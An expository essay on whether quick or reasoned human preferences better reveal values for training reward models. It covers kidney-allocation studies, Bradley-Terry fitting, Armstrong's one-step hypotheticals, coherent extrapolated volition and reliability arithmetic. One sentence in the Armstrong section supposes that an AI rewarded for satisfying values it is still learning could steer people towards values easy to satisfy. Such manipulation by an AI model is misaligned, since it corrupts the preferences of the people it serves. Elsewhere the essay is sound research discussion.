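# How reliable human preferences are when the answer takes several steps of reasoning

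## When a person's answer counts as evidence of their values

Preference elicitation is the practice of asking people what they prefer in order to learn what they value. Economists and pollsters have long used it, and AI developers now ask people to compare outputs or judge hypothetical cases, then fit a model to the answers. Some answers come from a glance at two options and others from a long chain of reasoning, and it is not obvious which kind is better evidence of a person's values.

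In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people online which of two patients should get a hospital's only kidney. Patient A would gain 25 years of life from the transplant, has two elderly dependents, has waited five years, is of normal weight and could work ten hours a week afterwards. Patient B would gain 20 years, has one elderly dependent, has waited seven years, is overweight and could work 30 hours a week. The median response time was seven seconds.

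Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, had twenty members of the public reason aloud about pairs from the earlier study. Faced with the same five differences, one participant counted three points for A (dependents, years of life, weight) and two for B (working hours, waiting time), counted dependents and years of life more heavily, and chose A. Another ignored waiting time because a two-year gap seemed small, and decided by years of life. A third had said earlier that working hours should not matter, but halfway through this comparison began to treat them as a sign of how well the patient would live after the operation.

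The seven-second choice is close to a *single-step judgement*, an answer that a person gives by making one comparison, without working through intermediate conclusions. The interviews produced *multi-step answers*, which people reach through a chain of reasoning that combines several considerations or intermediate conclusions. The distinction is not sharp, because anyone who reads a table of five features in seven seconds is presumably combining some considerations, and response time is only a rough guide to how many.

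### From comparisons to a trained system

The difference matters because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to score well on a *reward model*, a model that developers train on human comparisons or ratings to predict which outputs people prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one, typically in three to five seconds. One neural network learned to give preferred clips a higher number, called the reward, and another learned to act in ways that collected the most predicted reward.

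The outline is the same for language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. First, developers train a model that can follow a user's questions. Next, they collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model write answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

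Most reward models rest on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives it as the common choice. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two outputs, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of one point gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, and a gap of three gives it 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The kidney researchers fitted the same formula to choices between patients instead of outputs, with each patient's score a weighted sum of features.

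Each record used in the fit contains only a prompt, the answer the rater chose and the answer the rater rejected. Lambert notes that even when raters can mark how strongly they prefer one output, developers usually reduce the mark to a win or loss. A snap choice and a choice made after twenty minutes of argument therefore look the same in the data unless someone records the difference.

RLHF is now only one part of this stage of training, which Lambert says also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. He adds that the balance between human and AI-generated preference data in the latest models is unknown. Human answers still shape these systems, but outsiders cannot measure how much.

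*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether RLHF reflects genuine preferences, lists what the procedure assumes: the rater has a preference, the task captures it, and where raters disagree, pooling their answers recovers the true signal. The Bradley-Terry model allows only one kind of inconsistency, in which answers vary around a fixed gap in scores, and vary more when the gap is small. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the better option is obvious. Neither approach accounts for a bias that pushes answers in one direction. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this family of methods, warns that inference can go badly when the type and degree of a person's irrationality are unknown.

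The assumption that a person already has a preference seems weakest for unfamiliar questions. *Preference construction* means forming a preference while answering, from whatever comes to mind, instead of recalling one. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on an account by the political scientist John Zaller, in which a person has a range of considerations about a topic and samples from those that are salient when the question is asked. A different sample gives a different answer. In their view, such an answer still shows which considerations the person is inclined to weigh, but it may not hold in a new setting.

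*Anchoring* is a narrower effect, in which an irrelevant earlier number or cue pulls a later judgement towards it. Suppose a form asks how many extra years of life should outweigh two more years on the waiting list. A person who has just read "Case 40" at the top of the page may name a larger figure than one who read "Case 4". In a multi-step answer, the irrelevant number can also be a rough early guess that the person meant to discard.

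### Consistent answers can mislead

*Reliability* is the degree to which the same person gives the same answer when nothing relevant has changed. *Validity* is the degree to which an answer reflects what the person values. An answer can be reliable but not valid if the survey consistently measures something other than the person's values.

Most participants in the kidney interviews thought waiting time was important, but they meant different things by it. Some took it as a sign of urgency, some as a count of years spent ill, and some as a place in a queue that a hospital must respect to be fair. Someone who takes it as a sign of urgency might judge a hundred pairs of patients and always pick the one with the longer wait. Those choices would be completely consistent, but a model that developers fit to them would score long waits highly even when one patient joined the list yesterday with a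 year to live and the other has waited ten years and is in less need. One participant who valued waiting time raised almost exactly that case, and said the newcomer had to come first.

People who rate language model responses may interpret a word like "helpful" differently. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who always reads it as "informative", while others read it as "emotionally supportive" or "actionable". Asking that rater the same question twice won't reveal the difference. Interviews about how raters understand the criteria might, as might statistical tests for questions that work differently in different groups. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to text, contains a similar caution about evaluation. When the same pool of raters trains and grades a system, a good grade shows that the system fits those raters' judgements,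 but not that the judgements capture "what we really care about".

Reliability is still the easier of the two to check, because it only requires asking the question again. Two common measures of it are easy to confuse. *Test-retest agreement* is the share of repeated questions that get the same answer both times. *Response stability* is the share of a person's answers to one repeated question that match their most frequent answer. Someone who picks patient A over patient B in eight out of ten sessions has a response stability of 80%. With two options, response stability ranges from 50% to 100%.

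Giving the same answer in eight of ten sessions is less consistent than it sounds. The answers match in only 29 of the 45 possible pairs of sessions, or 64%. A person who tossed a coin every time would be expected to give their more common answer in about 62% of the ten sessions, rather than 50%, because chance alone usually makes one side come up more often. The share of sessions with the more common answer and the share of matching pairs are different scales, so figures need converting before anyone compares them.

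### Why an answer changes

When someone gives a different answer, the cause may be noise, influence from the question, or a change of mind they would endorse.

Noise includes errors from tiredness, lapses of attention and misreading. These errors have no consistent direction, so repeating questions and averaging the answers reduces them. Indifference also belongs in this category, though it fits a little awkwardly. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person who ranks two patients equally, and picks sometimes one and sometimes the other, may be following a steady policy even though the answers look unstable.

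The way a question is asked biases answers in a consistent direction. People choose differently when the same prospect is described as "90% survival" rather than "10% mortality", and the order of the options or an anchor can have a similar effect. Averaging does not remove this bias. If every rater reads the mortality wording, averaging a thousand answers instead of ten gives a more precise estimate of the biased result.

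If a person changes their mind and would endorse the change, the later answer is better evidence of their values than the earlier one. A reasonable test is to show the person both answers and the reason for the switch, then see whether they stand by the new one. Four of the twenty interviewees changed their view of whether some feature was relevant while reasoning about it. Two of them reversed their view on dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. This may have been reflection, but being asked for reasons also puts pressure on people, who may drop a view simply because they cannot defend it to a stranger. The study had no second round of interviews to check whether the new view lasted.

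In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues followed about 400 people through several sessions of choices about who should receive a kidney. Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. A developer should prefer their early answers if they were getting tired, but their late answers if they were working out what they really thought. The researchers concluded that choices alone could not show which had happened, and called for data on people's reasons.

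### Long reasoning, close calls and unfamiliar questions

Questions that take long reasoning tend to differ from quick ones in other ways as well. If a survey found that people change their answers to these questions more often, that would not be enough to show that reasoning unsettles preferences.

Questions that take several steps of reasoning tend to involve closer choices, because people deliberate more when the options are nearly equal. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, two options with almost equal scores will get almost evenly split answers, however the person arrives at them. So we should expect some instability on hard questions even if reasoning does no harm. How close a choice is also depends on the person making it. One interviewee cared about neither working hours nor waiting time, found that everything else favoured patient A, and so chose quickly even though the two patients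 differed in five ways.

Questions that take several steps of reasoning also tend to be less familiar. Ghafouri and colleagues note that even well-informed people may lack a stable opinion on a question they have not considered before. Few people, for example, have a settled view on how many years of life a dependent is worth. An answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter is called a *non-attitude*.

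The kidney surveys partly separate the effect of closeness from that of the number of differences. Boerstler and colleagues had another pair that also differed in all five features, but four of the five favoured the same patient. People gave the same answer when asked again far more consistently for this pair than for the one described at the start. Instability was much more clearly associated with closeness, which they estimated from each person's other choices, than with the number of differences. But their repeated pairs differed in only three to five features, a range too narrow to rule out an effect of the number.

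Response times are harder to interpret. On the contested pairs, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took longer. Keswani and colleagues found a modest link between slower answers and lower stability in their larger sample, and it remained after they controlled for how difficult each pair was for each person. The link is suggestive, but participants decided for themselves how long to think, and a difficulty estimate built from a simple weighted sum will miss some of what makes a pair hard, so the extra time may only reflect difficulty. Boerstler and colleagues say that they have no causal evidence and that future studies should manipulate the possible causes.

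### What a clean test would vary

To test whether reasoning itself makes answers less stable, researchers could show everyone the same kidney pair, randomly assign people either to choose at once or to work through every difference first, and repeat the question a week or two later. Because assignment is random, the choice would be, on average, equally close and equally unfamiliar for both groups. If reasoning makes answers less stable, test-retest agreement will be lower in the group that reasoned. If answers change because the choice is close, agreement should be about the same in both groups.

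The second round needs to be designed as carefully as the first. Someone who reasons in the first round and answers immediately a week later has changed both the method and the date. So half of each group should answer quickly the second time and half should reason again. Two reasoned answers that agree show that the person's reasoning reached the same conclusion twice, while a quick answer that matches an earlier reasoned one suggests that the person kept the conclusion. In either case, a person who recognises a pair may just repeat their earlier answer. To make repeated pairs harder to recognise, Boerstler and colleagues hid six of them among sixty choices, shuffled the features and swapped the patients from left to right. These precautions would probably work less well on people who have just spent ten minutes writing about patient A.

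Researchers would also want to vary closeness separately from length, using one-sided pairs that differ in many features and evenly balanced pairs that differ in two. Telling 85% agreement from 80% requires roughly 900 people in each of the two groups, assuming one question per person and the usual statistical thresholds.

Agreement rates would still not show why individual people switched. To find out, the researchers could change an irrelevant detail for a random part of the sample, such as the order of the features or a number at the top of the page, and attribute any resulting shift in answers to the way the question was asked. They could then show both answers to each person who switched and ask which one they stand by. It would be better not to reveal which answer came first, since people may defend whichever they gave last.

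## The arguments for short questions and for long reflection

Even if such an experiment found that people who work through every difference change their answers more often than people who choose at once, a developer might still have good grounds for training on the reasoned answers, since a stable answer can be a poor guide to what someone values. Writers on AI alignment have argued about this mostly without data. Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2019, proposed modeling a person's values from brief first reactions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano proposed defining those values by what the person would conclude after a great deal of thought, an idea with a precursor in John Rawls's moral philosophy.

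### Preferences inside mental models

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) argued that behaviour alone does not determine a person's preferences, so Armstrong looks for them in the mind instead. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he says that a person's actual preference at a given moment is whatever they are picturing as the better option. Someone who lies about what they want usually knows that what they say differs from what they picture. Armstrong accepts that he has chosen this definition and that the facts don't require anyone to adopt it.

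The mental models people use to make choices are small. A person deciding whether to invite a friend to a film has a model that contains the film, themselves, and the friend's presence or absence. Almost everything else in the universe could change without affecting it. Armstrong calls a preference within one such model a *partial preference*. It compares two situations that differ in one respect. Examples are wishing to be rich rather than poor and wanting to avoid an alley for fear of muggers.

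Armstrong's post *One-step hypothetical preferences* formalizes the idea. A mental model contains variables, and a state fixes the values of only some of them. A judgement *J* takes two states and returns a number. If *J*(A, B) is positive, the person prefers A, and the size of the number is the strength of the preference. Swapping the states flips the sign, so *J*(B, A) = −*J*(A, B). For most pairs *J* is undefined, because the person has never compared them. A typical reward model, by contrast, scores every output, including outputs unlike anything a rater has considered.

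One reader doubted the rule about signs because a person may prefer an apple to an orange today and the orange tomorrow, which looks like a contradiction. The reply was that the preference depends on circumstances, such as what the person ate yesterday. That is fair, but if any reversal can be explained by a hidden condition, the model fits every pattern of answers, and someone has to decide which conditions are real.

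### Why the question must be short and come first

Few partial preferences are active at any moment. Someone absorbed in explaining an idea isn't thinking about politics or music, though a question would bring either to mind. Armstrong elicits the inactive preferences with the *one-step hypothetical*, a brief question that makes a person picture a case and judge it while changing the person as little as possible. The person doesn't have to reply, and an email or something on a background television would also work if it prompted the judgement.

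"One-step" refers to how far a scenario is from ordinary life. Asking people to imagine their family living in space takes them one step away. A scenario that needs pages of description takes them further, and the description may sway their answer. Armstrong still wants unfamiliar questions, including new philosophical thought experiments. One of his examples is whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers discovered a living tribe of them.

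Length is limited because asking a question can create a preference where none existed, and a longer exchange gives the questioner more influence and can produce more extreme preferences. This is especially dangerous if developers reward an AI system for satisfying the same values it is still learning, because the system could score well by steering the person towards values that are easy to satisfy. Armstrong therefore stipulates that each hypothetical must be the first the person encounters in some short period, perhaps a week. A hundred hypotheticals then describe a hundred alternative versions of that week, each starting with the same person, unaltered by the other questions.

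Armstrong gives less weight to answers about extreme cases, such as heaven and hell or what to do if plants were conscious. People's concepts depend on certain features occurring together in normal life, and in strange cases they may not. It is unclear whether a conscious plant would still be a plant in the sense people care about. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he imagines someone breeding a race of people who strongly want to be slaves but do not enjoy it. Most objections to slavery assume coercion, and most people assume that wanting and enjoying roughly coincide, so familiar intuitions conflict in this case.

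Some answers about extreme cases also rest on a mistaken forecast. People often imagine that reaching a goal will satisfy them for years, when the feeling would fade soon. The reduced weight applies even if the person feels completely certain, so the designer is overruling the person's own confidence. Armstrong acknowledges this and says that someone with strong views on how to combine their preferences should be able to override many of his defaults.

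### The relic at Notre-Dame

Armstrong's main example of a question that doesn't fit the one-step format is set during the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral. The flames threaten a relic that some people believe is part of the True Cross. Ten firefighters could go in and save it, but there is a 10% chance that all ten will die. The question is whether they should go.

He writes out how he might reason and labels some steps as partial preferences and others as *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about which of one's preferences should count, or how much. In this example, the meta-preferences work as rules for weighing other preferences.

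| Step in the reasoning | Its role |
|---|---|
| The relic is not from the True Cross, but it is an important medieval object | Factual belief |
| He does not want objects like that destroyed | Preference |
| He should beware of favouring things just because they exist now | Rule for weighing |
| He does not much miss historical objects that people lost long ago | Preference |
| Millions of people would appreciate the relic in future, and that matters | Preference |
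| Believers, French people and those who respect history would want it saved, and their satisfaction counts for something | Preference |
| A 10% chance of ten deaths is similar to one certain death | Rule for weighing |
| It lacks the overtones of choosing a particular person to die | Rule for weighing |
| Firefighters accept such risks, so they do not get the extra weight he would give to innocent victims | Preference |
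| They are probably young, and the years they would lose matter | Preference |
| The relic's value and the value of the rest of a human life are things he can sensibly compare | Rule for weighing |

He concludes that the relic is probably not worth saving, but would change his mind if the risk were lower or the object more valuable.

A small change in the rules can reverse this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he values the relic at 0.8 of a life. The firefighters stay outside, because the expected loss is one life. If he cares about the same things but leaves out one step, the warning about favouring things that already exist, he values the relic at 1.1 lives and the firefighters go in.

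Armstrong denies that the final answer is a partial preference, because it comes from several mental pictures linked by a chain of reasoning. No single picture contains the worshippers, the museum visitors of the next century, the firefighters' remaining years and a warning about bias, with one comparison covering them all. The chain itself reflects a meta-preference, since it includes some considerations and leaves out others. He distinguishes *composite* answers like this from *simple* partial preferences, where a person forms one model and makes one comparison. Two simple answers to the same question would be that no object of merely sentimental value is worth a human life, and that ten lives are a small loss compared with something that millions have worshipped.

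His own labels don't follow the distinction neatly, since he calls the verdict on the relic a preference, just as he does its components. This may be because by the end he has reduced everything to one comparison, between a fairly valuable object and roughly one life, which does fit inside a single picture. If so, a composite answer can end with a simple one, and a developer who saw only the last step could not tell how much reasoning came before it.

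A composite answer is still useful to Armstrong, because it contains many partial preferences that a developer can extract. An ordinary preference dataset would keep only "do not go in". He would keep the concern for old objects, for other people's feelings and for the years at stake, each with a weight, and combine them outside the person's head. In the interview he describes his current method of putting preferences on a common scale, which gives the best possible outcome a score of one and the average outcome a score of zero. If *u* is one preference's original score for an outcome, its rescaled score is

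(*u* − average) / (best − average).

The designer multiplies each rescaled score by the strength of the preference and adds the results. Strong meta-preferences can change the weights. For preferences about what kind of person to be, the designer uses a gentler rule that avoids sacrificing any one of them too much.

Armstrong's method moves much of the multi-step reasoning from the person to the procedure that combines the pieces. This helps because a designer can inspect the procedure and apply it the same way every time. But the relic verdict could still flip, and it would now depend on the designer's choice of scale as well as on the person's preferences.

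### Pricing a violin

Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, shows how far the ideal is from what a researcher could do. In his example, an AI system tries to estimate how much a person values a small violin. In theory, it could consider the person's answers to any number of hypothetical questions, asked at different times of day and in different words. The prices in the example vary widely around an average of about 5.5. They differ between morning, midday and evening, and shift when the question accurately describes the violin as handmade.

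Given these patterns, the system could choose a "true" price in several ways. Suppose six morning prices average 4, six midday prices average 6, and two evening prices average 8. The plain average is about 5.4, but if each time of day counts equally, it is 6. One could also decide that the evening prices best reflect what the person values, or that their liking for handmade objects is a passing feeling that should not count. Armstrong would use the person's own meta-preferences to settle these questions.

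In practice, he says, the system gets one or two answers before its questions change how the person thinks about the violin, and further answers are "tainted". A single morning price of 4 would be a crude guess at the person's balanced average. But if the system has watched the person price many other objects and learned that their morning prices run about two below that average, it can correct the 4 to 6. The remedy is to learn a person's habits across many topics, so that no single topic needs many questions.

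Armstrong's theory describes how a person's answers would vary across imaginary occasions, each of them the first time the person is asked. A real participant in the repeated kidney surveys can be asked for the first time only once, and by the tenth session has already judged hundreds of patients. The surveys therefore measure reliability in people whom the earlier sessions may have changed.

He also concedes that people's answers to one-step hypotheticals will sometimes contradict each other, more often than their answers to everyday questions, because people have no settled reaction to a new problem. He does not expect the answers to be random, and he treats the way they vary with the wording as information about the person. That is plausible, but it means that the short questions he recommends for new moral problems are among the least reliable he could ask, so any advantage they have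 must be in validity.

### The case for reflection

In a comment on the violin post, the user tailcalled asked whether Armstrong had it backwards. People usually think opinions become more valid with longer thought, so perhaps the first answer is the tainted one.

Rawls worked out a version of this view, which he called *reflective equilibrium*, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with considered judgements about cases, leaving out those they made in fear, with little confidence, or with something to gain. They then look for principles that account for the judgements. When a principle clashes with a judgement, they revise whichever seems less convincing, and they continue until the principles and judgements fit together. The kidney interviewee who valued waiting time, but put a dying newcomer ahead of someone who had waited ten years, had reached such a clash. On this view, a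 first reaction has some authority, but the person may withdraw it.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar idea to the goals of a very powerful AI system. In his basic example, Fred wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. He asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision, but Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew the simple fact of where the diamond is.

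Yudkowsky then adds further kinds of improvement. Fred might plan to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but with another week's thought he would find a simpler way that he would prefer. He might also want to kill a man called Steve and explain that Steve hurts people. Suppose his real motive is hatred, he believes hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by the plan if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. A one-step hypothetical would probably produce the answer that Fred wants Steve dead, and asking for reasons would add a rationalisation. Only a longer process that drew on the kind of person Fred hopes to become would correct the answer.

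*Coherent extrapolated volition* is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wished to be. It covers only the points on which their extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky adds that people's wishes should also determine how the extrapolation is done. Arbital's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes people who know everything the AI knows, can consider all the arguments, and know themselves perfectly.

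Yudkowsky did not assume that this would always give an answer, and he named three quantities that describe how it can go wrong. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when a person has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when the person would reject a banana if given one and complain if not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree once it was explained, at a medium distance they would need long education and argument first, and at a long distance they would find the wish incomprehensible. When spread and muddle are too high, the system should leave the problem open and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess.

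In these terms, the two positions lie on one scale. A person's actual decision is at distance zero, and Armstrong describes one-step hypotheticals as the first tentative step of coherent extrapolated volition. He would stop there, at least for the basic data. Yudkowsky would go further, although he thinks ordinary people helping a friend should extrapolate only as far as the friend would readily agree.

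Christiano, who was first author of the 2017 paper on Atari games and simulated robots, tried to make the idea exact. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, specifies a goal by describing a process that would discover it, instead of listing what is good. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises the proposal in two steps. First, write down a mathematical model of one human brain. Then describe an environment in which that brain can spend centuries thinking about what is good, with whatever help the environment supplies. The goal is the utility function that the brain finally writes down, where a utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* puts a similar idea in one line:

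*U*(*w*) = how good I would judge the world *w* to be after an idealised process of reflection.

Nobody could run the process. The same summary compares it to defining *n* as the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which takes one sentence to define but cannot feasibly be computed exactly. The hope is that a capable AI system could estimate the result, as a mathematician can estimate *n*. Christiano claimed that this was the first precisely specified goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

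### Values underneath preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give a different reason to take long thought seriously. In their view, people construct preferences from values such as honesty, health or beauty, and from reasons that draw on those values. On their account, a person first evaluates the options separately under each value, then trades the evaluations off against each other where possible, and finally decides.

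The relic example fits this well. The person evaluates the object's history, the feelings of believers and the firefighters' lives, then decides how to trade relics off against lives, then answers. If people normally arrive at preferences this way, composite answers are normal, and many that seem simple are composites the person worked out long ago. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people can store the results of these stages through experience, so that later choices become habitual. A surgeon's instant reaction to a kidney case might draw on twenty years of argument, so the length of an answer would be little evidence of how much reasoning went into it.

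They also favour models that treat human errors as the result of using limited time and mental effort sensibly. On that approach, a model that learns from people's choices should give more weight to decisions made after longer deliberation, which is close to the opposite of Armstrong's rule. However, they propose a way to interpret decisions and offer no measurement showing that longer deliberation brought people closer to their values. Their argument also assumes that people put the effort into finding a better answer, but they can put the same effort into defending their first one.

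They are closer to Armstrong in thinking that a bare choice hides the reasons a developer would need to extend it to new cases. They would therefore want to recover those reasons, along with the trade-offs. They also accept that some trade-offs fail. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure country without political freedom may find neither better without finding them equal. If a survey forces a choice, the answer may be nearly arbitrary, and more time to think will not necessarily help.

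### Does more thought make the answer better?

The disagreement is smaller than the example of Fred and the diamond suggests, because Armstrong also wants to remove the effects of false beliefs and would give Fred box B. If someone wants to date a particular person because they think it will make them happy and respected, his procedure records a wish for happiness and respect, and drops the wish for the date if the belief is false. The dispute is over changes of mind that facts can't show to be right or wrong, such as the interviewee's decision, halfway through a comparison, that working hours mattered after all.

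Armstrong's worry about taint is strongest when someone else is guiding the thought. When a person changes their mind on a walk around the block, no questioner has chosen what they heard. The violin argument does not distinguish between these situations, and much of the force of tailcalled's objection comes from the case of private thought. But Armstrong warns that even when people think privately, their views may simply drift if they think for a very long time. Neither the length of the thinking nor the person's confidence at the end would show whether their views had drifted.

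Another reader asked whether one-step hypotheticals reveal hidden preferences or force people to invent them. A person might answer the Neanderthal question at random and later find reasons why the answer must be right. Armstrong replied that this does not matter, because nobody will ask all these questions. His reply works for his definition, which concerns only first reactions. It does not help a company that does ask raters such questions, because each answer becomes part of the rater's history and may affect the next one. Short questions reduce this problem but avoid it completely only for the first question a rater answers.

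*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* makes a more basic objection, that people are poor judges of how to combine their preferences. Armstrong relies on their meta-preferences for this, and collects those in the same brief way. The critique describes this as handing the job to "amnesiac single-shot modules", because each answer comes from someone with no memory of the others and no chance to notice that together they lead to an absurd result. In the discussion below it, the critic adds that people make contradictory statements about what an AI should do with the future, without nearly enough time to think about the problem.

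The best argument for reflection seems to be that people have no useful instant reaction to some questions. It may be reasonable to ask for an instant reaction to a burning relic, because people have some feeling for relics and for fires. But few people have an instant reaction worth recording on whether a weighted sum is the right way to combine their moral views. A similar problem arises when a value has to cover new cases. One reader of Armstrong's agenda said they valued positive conscious experience but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having any. To extend the preference, they would have to do some philosophy. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this and assigned the problem to the part of his project that connects words and concepts to the world, but it is just as hard there.

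### There is no single way to think for longer

Reflection has a similar weakness, because a developer who wants to know what someone would conclude after a year of thought must decide what happens during the year. The developer has to choose which arguments the person hears, in what order and tone of voice, who the person spends time with and how much they sleep. Ten arguments can be put in 3,628,800 orders. A critic of Yudkowsky's proposal, writing as Marcello, pointed out that a person's mood on hearing an argument could affect whether they came to trust it, and that later conclusions would build on that.

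Wei Dai argues that someone given different life experiences will become a different person with different values. Placing copies of one person in many virtual environments would therefore produce many sets of values, with no obvious way to pick out the original's. Armstrong agrees that the order in which people learn things can change their preferences, and this is one of his reasons for staying close to their starting point.

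Armstrong's best-known illustration is a story about himself, under the name "Mahatma Armstrong". He wants to be more compassionate, becomes so, and then wants to be more compassionate still. After several rounds he values insects as much as humans, then rocks as much as humans, and finally he removes humanity because of the damage it does to mountains. Each version of him approves of the next, but the original would be appalled by the last. Reflective equilibrium, as Armstrong defines it, requires only that a person's preferences and their views about those preferences agree with each other. A person can meet that requirement however much their preferences have changed, and someone with no preferences at all meets it perfectly.

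Rawls might answer that nobody who kept weighing their considered judgements would reach that conclusion, since "do not kill everyone for the sake of a mountain" is about as firm as judgements get. That is a good answer for someone who revises one judgement at a time and remembers the old ones, but it is weaker when each new self has full authority to discard what the last one believed.

Many of these proposals rest on the philosophical view that what a person should value depends on what an idealised version of them would value. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, describes three problems with this view. The first is circularity, because choosing an idealising procedure already seems to require the values it was supposed to supply. The second is indeterminacy, because different reasonable procedures may give different results. The third is passivity, because a person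 who only tries to predict their ideal self treats as a discovery something they partly have to decide. Carlsmith thinks people can still defer to imagined, wiser versions of themselves as much as they choose, but he doubts that this gives them a uniquely authoritative standard, at least without strong assumptions about how people would actually change.

Yudkowsky's measure of spread partly answers this objection. If the outcome depends on the order of arguments, the system should detect that and refrain from acting on the question. This makes the proposal safer, but if almost every interesting moral question turns out to depend on the order, coherent extrapolated volition would mostly rule out disasters that nobody wants. Some defenders are content with that. Others say they would happily accept the result of one honest run of a good process, even knowing that a second run would have gone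 differently, because both outcomes would be far better than most alternatives.

That may be enough for someone choosing a future for humanity, but it is a less satisfactory account of one person's values. If two equally careful runs end with "save the relic" and "let it burn", we can't say that either is what this person really thinks about the relic. A more modest version would stop the reflection early. One suggestion in these debates is that moderate extra thought moves people in a fairly consistent direction, while unlimited thought leads them to many different conclusions. If that is right, the best amount of reflection is somewhere between a first reaction and several centuries, and we could find it only by measuring.

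### What each side predicts

Armstrong's view implies that the considerations behind a composite answer should be more stable than the verdict. Researchers could test this by asking people about the relic twice, some weeks apart, and coding both the verdict and the considerations they mention. If he is right, most people will again say that they care about the firefighters' lost years, including many who reverse their verdict. But people may agree with "I care about human life" both times because it is hard to deny. A fairer test would ask people how much each consideration counts, and put those ratings and the verdict on comparable scales.

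He should also expect earlier questions to affect later answers. Researchers could test this by randomly asking some people the violin question first and others twentieth. A difference between the groups would show that the preceding questions had changed the answer. If answers shifted in the direction those questions were slanted, influence would be a better explanation than learning. For unfamiliar questions, wording and time of day should explain a good part of the disagreement between a person's answers. If they explain none of it, the contradictions he hopes to learn from are closer to noise.

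If the case for reflection is right, people's answers should converge as they reflect for longer. Suppose two groups hear the same arguments about the relic in opposite orders, and after an hour 60% of one group would send the firefighters in, against 40% of the other. That 20-point gap should shrink as people get more time and return to the arguments they heard first. A gap that stayed the same or grew would support Wei Dai's and Marcello's objection.

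Convergence alone would not be enough, because Mahatma Armstrong's path could also lead everyone to the same answer. Final answers should still differ between people who started with different concerns. Someone who at first cared greatly about religious heritage should, on average, remain more willing to take risks for the relic than someone who did not. If final answers depend heavily on the order of the arguments and hardly at all on the person, the procedure is measuring its own effects rather than the person's preferences.

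Researchers could test Yudkowsky's idea of short distance more directly. They could show people who have not yet reflected the conclusion that similar people reached after reflection, along with the reasons, and ask whether they accept it as their own. Ready agreement would favour the reflective answer. Refusal would be harder to interpret, since Armstrong expects people to reject almost any account of their values that a machine gives them, just because it came from outside. A comparison group would need to read an equally well-argued case for the opposite conclusion. If both groups accept what they read at the same rate, they are responding to the quality of the writing.

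Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' account suggests testing people who waver by slightly improving one option, such as cutting the firefighters' risk from 10% to 9%. Someone who was exactly indifferent should now choose to send them in, but someone who cannot compare relics with lives may be as undecided as before. Training a reward model on that second person's forced choice would assign a number to a preference the person doesn't have.

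## How errors in reasoning affect a model trained on the answers

A person with a settled preference can still make mistakes in reasoning out an answer. How much these mistakes harm a reward model depends on how they combine. In one simple model, longer reasoning makes answers less accurate and less repeatable, and in another it does the opposite. Both are only illustrations with invented numbers, but they help show what we would need to know about real reasoning.

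### When every step has to be right

Suppose voters are deciding whether to repeal an exemption from a ban. To vote the way they want, they have to work out what the ban forbids, what the exemption allows and what repeal would do. A voter who misreads one of these votes the opposite way from what they intended, though a second misreading cancels the first.

Let each of *n* yes/no steps be right with probability *q*, independently of the others. Score a right step +1 and a wrong step −1, so that the average score of a step is *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1. The product of all the scores is +1 whenever the number of errors is even, which is exactly when the final answer is right. Since the steps are independent, the product averages (2*q* − 1)^*n*, and so

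P(right) = (1 + (2*q* − 1)^*n*) / 2.

If *p* is the chance of a right answer, a person who goes through the chain twice gives matching answers when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

With *q* = 0.95, the results are:

| Steps | Chance of a right answer | Test-retest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

If someone gets each step right 95% of the time, their answers on two attempts at a ten-step problem will agree only slightly more often than chance. Agreement falls faster than accuracy because a slip in either attempt can cause a mismatch. Two attempts at a five-step problem involve ten chances to slip, so agreement over five steps equals accuracy over ten.

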